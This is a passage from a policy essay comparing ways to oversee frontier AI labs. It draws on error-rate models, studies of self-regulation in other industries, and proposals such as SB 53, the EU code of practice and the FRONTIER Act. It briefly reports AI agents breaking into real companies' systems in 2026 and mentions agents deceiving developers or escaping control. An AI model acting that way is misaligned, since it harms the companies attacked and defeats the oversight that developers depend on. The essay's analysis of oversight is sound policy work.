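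Bostrom and colleagues also calculated the effect when people's errors are normally distributed. If a step's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a person acting alone would wrongly take it about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50 percent.

A lab can partly correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if every other lab had decided against a similar release. It should then demand stronger evidence of safety than its own estimate alone would require. To do this, it has to know how many labs face the same choice, and it would help to know what they decided. An agency that talks to all of them could give the lab this information, even without the power to stop a release.

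The labs could also vote. If each of the five errs 5 percent of the time, independently, a majority would be wrong only about 0.1 percent of the time. But each would need access to the others' evidence, and an agreement among competitors to block one another's products would invite an antitrust suit. Bostrom and colleagues' other suggestions include deferring to existing laws and institutions, which could let one body decide.

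### One agency check for all five

Now suppose an agency decides whether models with a given ability and set of safeguards are safe to release, and it wrongly clears dangerous ones 10 percent of the time. If the five labs keep checking as carefully as before, a dangerous release requires both a lab and the agency to make a mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance of a dangerous release is 10 percent of 23 percent, or about 2 percent.

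If the labs stop checking because the agency does it for them, the chance rises to 10 percent. That is less than 23 percent, even though the agency errs twice as often as any lab. With one lab, relying on the agency would raise the risk from 5 to 10 percent. At these error rates, a single agency check does better than the labs' own checks when there are three or more labs.

The agency's advantage depends on making one decision that covers everyone. If it judged five different models, made independent errors and had no help from the labs, at least one dangerous model would get through 41 percent of the time. Agencies therefore have less of an advantage when each model raises new questions, and more reason to make sure labs keep testing.

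If all five labs use the same faulty test and always fail together, the chance of any dangerous release falls from 23 to 5 percent, although all five would then release dangerous models at once when they fail. Errors shared between the labs and an agency instead raise the risk, because they make the agency's check less useful. If the agency misses half of the dangerous models that get past the labs, its check lowers the 23 percent chance only to about 11 percent.

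Real labs hire from one another and use similar tests, so they probably share some errors, which would put the risk in this example between 5 and 23 percent. An agency gains most by looking for dangers in ways that labs don't.

The same mathematics applies when any one body can block something useful. If a model that helps repair software needs approval from five agencies, and each wrongly refuses 5 percent of the time, there is a 23 percent chance that defenders won't get it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the vetoes held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. They also warn that national laws can recreate the original curse between countries, since the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow a risky step. If two countries each relied only on an agency with a 10 percent error rate, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least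 one would allow a dangerous release.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues had already considered this kind of objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They also accepted that if other pressures already hold people back too much, the curse may bring the amount of action closer to the right level. Frontier labs are mostly under pressure to release, so the curse probably worsens their existing bias.

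### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation better controls a risk.

The first factor is who knows more about the risk. If companies do, liability has the advantage because it lets them choose the precautions. Liability therefore suits technical choices, such as how to train a model to refuse requests. The case for regulation is stronger where the right precaution depends on government intelligence that labs don't have.

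Shavell's second factor is whether the company could pay for the harm. The damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any lab's assets, which favours regulation. For a smaller accident, such as a hack that costs another company $50 million, a large lab can pay in full and liability works much better.

The third factor is the chance that nobody will sue. Shavell's reasons include harm that is hard to trace, appears long afterwards or is spread over many people. After a pandemic, investigators might never learn that the attacker had used an AI model, or which of several models had given the crucial help. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 were easier to trace because several labs disclosed what had happened. *Liability for accidents* (2008) explains that courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If a company pays for only one in four of the harms it causes,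 damages should be four times the harm. This remedy fails in the worst cases, where the company could not pay even the original sum.

Administrative cost, the last factor, usually favours liability, since courts are needed only after harm occurs, while an agency has to work all the time. But Shavell cites estimates that litigation costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. For frontier AI, this factor has little bearing on catastrophic risk because there are few developers to supervise. The demand on scarce safety specialists' time matters more.

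The four factors do not all favour the same choice, and Shavell's usual answer was to combine liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he gives an example in which companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm and a regulator can't tell which are the most dangerous. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires each company to spend about $86 on care. If companies also face liability, have $80,000 in assets and expect a lawsuit after 90 percent of accidents, the best standard falls to $70. Liability leads most companies to spend more than $70, so the standard affects only those that could do the least harm.

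When companies have assets of $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, liability becomes too weak to add anything, and the best standard returns to $86. In the largest AI catastrophes, labs would be able to pay for a much smaller share of the harm than the companies in this example. The standard for those dangers should therefore be about as strict as it would be without liability.

Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies don't. In the version with $80,000 in assets, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 if the regulator knows that accidents would do $10,000 more damage than companies expect. If accidents would do $10,000 less damage than companies expect, the best standard is zero, because liability already makes companies more careful than they need to be. He assumed that the regulator could not pass on what it knew, for instance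 because the information was too technical. Classified intelligence about an attacker's plans would create the same problem.

The lower standard of $70 makes sense only if companies that meet it remain liable for the harm they cause. With a safe harbour, the regulator would have to raise the standard again.

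## What other hazardous industries show

The figures in these models are invented, but researchers have measured what happened in some older industries when companies policed themselves and when governments checked on them. None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI, so each result applies only partly.

### A voluntary code for chemical companies

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that every member had to adopt.

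The code worked much like a lab's safety framework. It listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress every year. The company's chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

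King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used mandatory emissions reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 3,606 factories, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain because it lost statistical significance once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but neither analysis showed members improving faster.

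Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised its progress since joining. The code probably did not cause that progress, but this became clear only when members were compared with non-members. Labs with safety frameworks have also strengthened their safeguards, but there is no similar group of frontier labs without frameworks to compare them with.

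Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion. They studied 3,278 plants and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, so both estimates depend on how dangerous those plants would have been without the code. The larger estimate is statistically significant only by a weak standard,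 and the effect on fatal accidents was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

If the code did prevent accidents but not pollution, the likely reason is that accidents cost the companies themselves more. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that an explosion raises a company's liability and insurance costs, and that managers can often prevent one cheaply by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution tends to require new equipment and may save the company nothing. Labs likewise have a stronger financial incentive to prevent some harms than others.

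From 2005, the association required members to have outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which should make it easier for labs to notice when one of them is careless. But Responsible Care added to federal safety and pollution laws that chemical plants already had to obey, whereas AI labs' safety frameworks cover many dangers for which the law sets no minimum.

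### When the company supplies the evidence

AI labs have a reason to underrate the danger of their own models, as Anthropic has acknowledged. Banks have had a similar incentive since 2007, when the international rules called Basel II let them use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under Basel II, a bank that reported a lower chance of its borrowers defaulting could hold less capital.

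Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change in Germany, where 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the new approach. Supervisors had to approve each risk model first, so a bank switched over one group of loans at a time. Sometimes a company had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had switched the relevant loans. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the bank that had switched could hold less capital by giving a low estimate.

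Banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when capital requirements depended on them, and banks short of capital gave especially low estimates. Banks charged at least as much interest on these loans as on others, which suggests that they knew the real risk. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent, if the requirement had reflected actual defaults.

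Supervisors had approved all of these models, and banks had to show that they had used each one internally for at least three years. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, which made understated risk very hard to spot. Behn and colleagues think the incentive gradually affected how well the models measured risk, especially for new loans, but they do not accuse the banks of fraud.

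This is strong evidence against relying on a company's own risk estimate when that estimate determines its costs. It also counts against elaborate regulation, and Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. But the earlier simple rules required the same capital for every loan in a broad category, so banks could earn more by picking the riskiest loans in each category.

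Loans default often enough that researchers could compare the banks' estimates with what happened. Nobody can do this with a lab's estimate that a model is unlikely to contribute to a pandemic. An agency could still adapt the comparison with interest rates by looking at what a lab says when its incentives differ. If a lab tells customers that its model does the work of an expert biologist, but tells officials that the model adds little to a novice's abilities, the officials should ask the lab to explain the difference.

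Aircraft manufacturers supply even more of the evidence about their own products. For more than 50 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let some of the manufacturers' employees inspect and approve parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the agency's own staff is limited. People who want to leave AI safety to labs make much the same argument.

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to the company. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to oversee 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

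Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The committee's investigators found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had raised important problems inside the company but had not told the agency, because no rule required it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

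The FAA failed as well. Its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, and the committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the new software until after the first crash.

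Delegation does not always end this way. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year, while manufacturers did much of the certification. Delegation seems to have become dangerous when the FAA gave up most of the work and kept too few people to check the rest. An AI agency could easily end up in the same position. CAISSI's budget would pay for about 25 specialists for all the labs together, roughly the number of engineers the FAA had for Boeing alone.

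The FAA also had decades of detailed standards, so Boeing's employees knew what to check. A lab that certified its own models today would often have to decide on a standard before judging whether the models met it.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear power companies have policed one another more successfully. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other power companies to evaluate each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest.

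The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees's conclusion is hard to test because every American operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO may not deserve all the credit.

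INPO also relied on the NRC for discipline. King and Lenox, who compared INPO with Responsible Care, repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time they wrote, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO made only two such referrals in about twenty years, so everyday discipline must have come mostly from other companies' pressure. But a chief executive who ignored that pressure knew that the NRC could close the plant.

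Competition among nuclear power companies was also weak. Many had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so they lost no customers by telling one another how they had fixed a fault. Like them, AI labs are few, but the labs compete for the same customers and race to release better models, so they have more to lose by sharing what they know. They also have less to fear from ignoring one another, since no US agency has legal authority over frontier models as clear as the NRC's authority over reactors.

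### Inspections chosen at random

It is usually hard to tell whether government inspections make workplaces safer, because inspectors tend to go where someone has been hurt or has complained. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by inspecting some randomly chosen workplaces in high-injury industries.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 workplaces that a government agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but did not. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4 percent drop in injuries and a 26 percent drop in injury costs. The inspected companies did not measurably lose jobs or sales, or fail more often, so they apparently had not become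 safer just by doing less work.

The inspectors knew far less about each business than its managers did, but they could recognise an unguarded saw. Some AI precautions are just as easy for an outsider to check, such as whether an agent can reach the open internet or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. Checking whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus is much harder, because an inspector has nothing as standard as a saw guard to look for.

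The experiment measured the added effect of a visit in a state that already had safety rules and fines. It is good evidence for enforcing sensible rules, but it doesn't show that officials will write them.

### The delay to coronavirus testing

In early 2020, American officials imposed a rule that made the coronavirus pandemic worse. Hospital and university laboratories could normally develop and use medical tests without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drugs and medical devices. But once the government declared a public health emergency on January 31, laboratories needed the FDA's authorisation before they could use their own coronavirus tests.

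On February 4, the FDA authorised a test designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many state and local laboratories soon found that one of its components did not work properly, but they had no other authorised test. The CDC also advised testing mainly people who had recently been in China or had been near a known case, so doctors had little chance of noticing that the virus was spreading in the United States.

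The FDA changed course on February 29, letting qualified laboratories start using tests they had validated themselves and apply for authorisation afterwards. By then the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks. Nobody can say how many deaths earlier testing would have prevented, since that depends on what officials and the public would have done with the results.

The original rule had a sensible purpose, because an infectious person wrongly cleared by a test can spread the disease. In March, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infections, without reviewing them first. Many were inaccurate, and in May the agency required their makers to apply for authorisation. Its mistake in February was to apply one slow procedure to every laboratory when a delay was more dangerous than an imperfect test, and to leave them with no alternative if the only authorised test failed.

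The closest parallel in AI is the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In both cases, officials worried about a flaw in a tool and gave too little weight to what people needed it for. The parallel is weaker for a model that could help cause a pandemic, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, the way a laboratory can withdraw a bad test. Waiting for approval makes more sense for such a model. The harm in February came mostly from a binding rule, since other laboratories could have used their own tests if the FDA had only recommended the CDC's.

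### Auditors and the companies that pay them

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

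Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left one under the old rules. For the other group, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

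Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, mainly those that had polluted the most. The regulator had not changed its limits or penalties, but factories could no longer count on a false report to hide a serious violation.

Duflo and colleagues made several changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. But it shows that an auditor's independence can matter a great deal even when their skills stay the same. If Responsible Care's certifiers depended on the companies they certified, this may help explain why outside certification did so little for the program.

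An auditor can measure smoke with a probe, and someone else can repeat the measurement a few days later, but much of an AI audit involves judgment, such as whether a lab's monitoring is good enough, so two honest auditors may disagree. Gujarat also had many qualified auditors to assign, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and some of them depend on labs for access. But outsiders could repeat some AI tests, and the accord between the White House and six companies leaves the companies to hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories used to.

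### What recurs

The cases differ in who checked the companies, who chose the checker and whether anyone could impose a penalty.

| Case | Who did most of the checking | Who chose the checker | Penalty for bad practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company | The company | None in practice | Pollution no better than at non-members, but perhaps fewer accidents |
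| German banks | The bank, with approval from supervisors | The bank and the state | Possible, but understatement was hard to detect | Risk understated |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly Boeing employees | Mostly Boeing | Possible, but mild | Two crashes |
| Nuclear operators | INPO, alongside the NRC | The industry and the state | A shutdown by the NRC | Probably much safer plants |
| Random inspections in California | State inspectors | The state | Fines | 9.4 percent fewer injuries |
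| Gujarat under the old system | A private auditor | The factory | Possible, but false reports hid violations | Most violations missed |
| Gujarat under the new system | A private auditor | The regulator, at random | Unchanged | More honest reports and less pollution |

Self-regulation worked best where someone outside the industry could punish a company that ignored it. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that these systems work less well without capable leadership, clear requirements,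 checks on compliance or a means of enforcement. Their finding is a judgment from case studies and concerns only security precautions.

A penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. In 2015, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA investigations, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations happened. If a lab could save $5 million by skipping a test, and an inspector would discover this one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. Under SB 53's $1 million maximum, the expected fine for one violation would be $100,000.

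Inspectors could raise the odds of discovery instead. There are so few frontier AI labs that an agency could visit all of them, so choosing labs at random would add little. It would help more to choose at random which training run or week of monitoring logs to examine, because a lab that didn't know what inspectors would ask for couldn't prepare one tidy example and neglect the rest.

Shared fate, where one company's accident hurts all its competitors, gives an industry a reason to police itself, but companies can also respond by protecting their reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the damage a chemical accident did to other companies in the industry increased after a major crisis and decreased once the industry had set up its self-regulation programme, Responsible Care. The programme had therefore made companies less exposed to one another's mistakes,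 although other studies found that it did not reduce members' pollution. King and Lenox warned that a trade association can work on public perception instead of the underlying problem.

Labs' fortunes are partly linked because a catastrophe caused by one could lead governments to restrict them all. A joint safety promise might calm the public and so weaken the threat of restrictions, whether or not the labs became any safer. That threat is also a weak incentive for a struggling lab, or for a foreign developer that American rules would not reach.

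### Industries that could learn from accidents

These comparisons are limited mainly because most of the industries learned from frequent failures. Workers get hurt and borrowers default every year, so inspectors and bank supervisors can find out whether their methods work. A first AI catastrophe might be so large that it would leave little chance to apply its lessons.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 serious chemical industry accidents over 23,780 plant-years (one plant operating for one year is one plant-year), which was barely enough data to detect a large effect. Five AI labs would need more than 4,700 years to accumulate as many lab-years, so no one will be able to compare catastrophe rates under self-direction and agency guidance.

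A long period without a disaster is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2 percent a year, there would be an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that aviation's excellent record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. A lab or an agency could become complacent in the same way after a few years without a disaster.

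Minor accidents and near-misses can provide some of the missing experience, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. It caused no known deaths, but it frightened the industry into founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke into real systems may have had a similar effect on labs' containment practices, but labs learned much less from them about biological misuse.

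A near-miss helps only if the right people hear about it. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft malfunctioned in the same way on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but did not mention the switches. The next crew did not know about the switches, and all 189 people on board died.

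## Arrangements that divide the decision

Most current proposals give different people the job of noticing that an AI model is dangerous and the power to act on it. For instance, a lab may write its own precautions, while an outsider checks them and a court or an official can stop a release.

The proposals differ most when the parties disagree. Suppose a lab wants to release a model that, according to its own tests, gives a novice little help with growing a dangerous virus. An outside tester repeats the work with experienced virologists and concludes that the model would get a novice past a step where most attempts fail. Both are honest and competent, and neither can prove the other wrong. The rules the lab is under then determine whether the release goes ahead.

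### California's SB 53

SB 53 lets each lab write its own safety framework, and the state can punish a lab that breaks its framework or lies about it. Officials write no guidance on precautions, so there is no risk of them writing bad guidance. An earlier draft let the Attorney General revise the law's main definitions by regulation. Legislators removed that power, and a state department now only recommends changes to the definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

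The framework must cover national and international standards, independent assessments, protection of unreleased weights and responses to incidents, among other subjects listed in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The lab must also publish a report on each new model with the results of its risk assessments.

A lab can mention every required subject without saying much about any of them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that xAI complied by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms. He saw no realistic way for California to make the company disclose as much as its competitors usually do.

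Little is public about the first year of California's frontier AI law. Labs must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. State officials may share the reports with the Governor, the Legislature and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet count the incidents.

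The law's definitions may also have kept some of the year's best-known incidents out of the reports. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident in which an agent broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone would count only if it met another part of the definition, for example because the agent deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

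In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues called SB 53 a critical first step. They wrote that legislators who act too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by providing evidence for later laws, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They urged California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, to strengthen the organisations that can assess labs, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which gives an office best known for handling wildfires and earthquakes some expertise in AI.

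More evidence should improve the next law, but it does little about a danger that arrives before then.

### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, or they can use other methods if they show the Commission that those methods are adequate.

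The experts and the labs share the task of choosing precautions. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each lab sets and must justify its own limits on acceptable risk. It sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each new model before putting it on the market. Under the code, labs should also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a lab has searched for a qualified one and found none.

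Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to prove compliance by other means. OpenAI later cited American companies' signatures as one of the building blocks for a US federal system.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, a far more serious threat than California's $1 million per violation. Four months is too short to judge how well the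 Commission will use these powers.

This arrangement gives labs a reason to take precautions they might otherwise skip, and it lets a lab use a better method than the experts know. But proving a new method adequate takes time and carries legal risk, so a lab may settle for the code's method when its own is only slightly better. The code reduces this problem by calling for state-of-the-art evaluations instead of prescribing one test. This also makes it harder for a signatory to rely on an old test after better ones appear.

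### Licensed verifiers

Both California and the EU depend on public offices to understand what labs send them. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), that would have officials license private specialists to do this work. Each lab with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would assess twice a year whether the lab was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

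CAISI (now CAISSI) would license the verifiers. Each applicant would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date. CAISI would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. Officials would not have to choose one method for every lab, but they would still have to know enough to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

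The main objection is that labs would pay the verifiers and could look for a lenient one. Bullock made this argument about an Illinois law that requires audits but does not explicitly empower any agency to write rules for them. He expected auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thought the federal draft could avoid this because CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum audit requirements.

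Licensing verifiers may not be enough if labs can choose among them. Suppose four licensed verifiers each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving an inadequate framework, and their errors are independent. If an official picks one at random, the lab gets a wrong approval 20 percent of the time. If the lab can find out how each would decide before hiring one, it can get a wrong approval 59 percent of the time. The factories in Gujarat could choose lenient auditors in the same way until the regulator began assigning them. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomes a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition could produce better tests, but only if the customers want strict ones.

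Bullock also noted that under the draft, CAISI could penalise a lab for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records, but it was unclear what would happen if the verifier found the lab's precautions inadequate.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees the day they introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He liked that it would license verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

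According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security handle the licensing and set minimum requirements for labs' frameworks. In the delegation model, a floor of this kind did better than either a fixed rule or letting the lab decide freely. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Smaller developers with at least $1 billion in spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. A struggling competitor, which may have the most reason to take risks, could therefore face the weaker check.

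A verifier that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, development or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify the order at a hearing. The lab could go to court after the hearing.

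These rules address several faults of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which came without an explanation of the specific concern. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

The verifier has much less power when the danger is not imminent. A lab would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The lab would also publish a redacted version of the original assessment. These steps would embarrass a lab that ignored good advice, but the bill's verification rules set no fine for rejecting a recommendation.

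The test for adequate precautions is also hard to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that expects a model to speed up medical research would accept more risk than one that doubts this, even if both agree on how large the risk is. The verifier, a private company hired by the lab, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's limits on the agency

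Anthropic opposed a new agency in 2024 but proposed a larger role for one in its June 2026 policy framework. Under the proposal, each covered lab would regularly hire an independent evaluator, which would see the unredacted risk report and have access to the lab's most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the lab about the level of risk. The lab could protect confidential information but generally could not suppress criticism.

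Anthropic recognised the danger of "evaluator shopping". It suggested that public agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning, and that highly rated ones could be assigned to labs at random, especially when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on a single lab.

Under one option Anthropic describes, an agency could act if a lab failed to complete or publish the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was too close to the lab, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the lab or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the lab fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

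Anthropic offered legislators several ways to limit this power. They could require the agency to persuade a court before imposing any remedy, though it could take a temporary measure if catastrophe was imminent. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This second limit protects labs from an official who misunderstands a model, but it makes the choice of evaluator decisive. If a lenient evaluator cleared a model that government specialists were sure was dangerous, they could do nothing unless they found another of the listed failures.

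This limit is therefore much safer if the lab can't choose its evaluator. Anthropic presents random assignment only as an option for agencies. It also hopes that a government body will eventually be able to do the evaluations itself. Legislators would then have to decide whether that body's finding of danger counted as an evaluation, which could justify a ban, or as the agency's own assessment, which could not.

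Anthropic would not give labs a safe harbour for complying. A lab that passed every check could still be liable for a catastrophe, so it would have a reason to fix dangers the evaluator missed.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), who marked up the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued that even a lab's duty to wait for the evaluation would depend on the agency's capacity, because the lab could release its model if CAISI missed a legal deadline.

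Suppose six labs each submit four models a year, and testing each model takes five people two months. CAISI would need 20 full-time testers. Its current budget would pay for about 25 people, leaving five for everything else. If the labs doubled their releases, about half the models would reach the public without a completed evaluation.

Khan also found that the plan depends on measuring loss of control and how far AI is speeding up its own development, and there is no agreed way to measure either. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these measures with the companies they would be applied to. The blueprint uses "severe risk" in several important places without defining it. It would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before CAISI was ready, it would override SB 53 with no working federal system to replace it.

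OpenAI also wants private assessors to examine labs periodically. Khan replied that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs. But the government would need access to the models and enough people who know how to test them.

Denying the agency a veto has some advantages. An agency that misjudges a model can't keep it from people who would use it to repair software. A published warning also makes it harder for the lab to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI accepts that labs should remain accountable for severe harms and opposes blanket safe harbours. Khan considered accountability the part of the blueprint that would give the other duties consequences, but noted that legislators would still have to turn the principle into a workable standard.

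### Compulsory insurance

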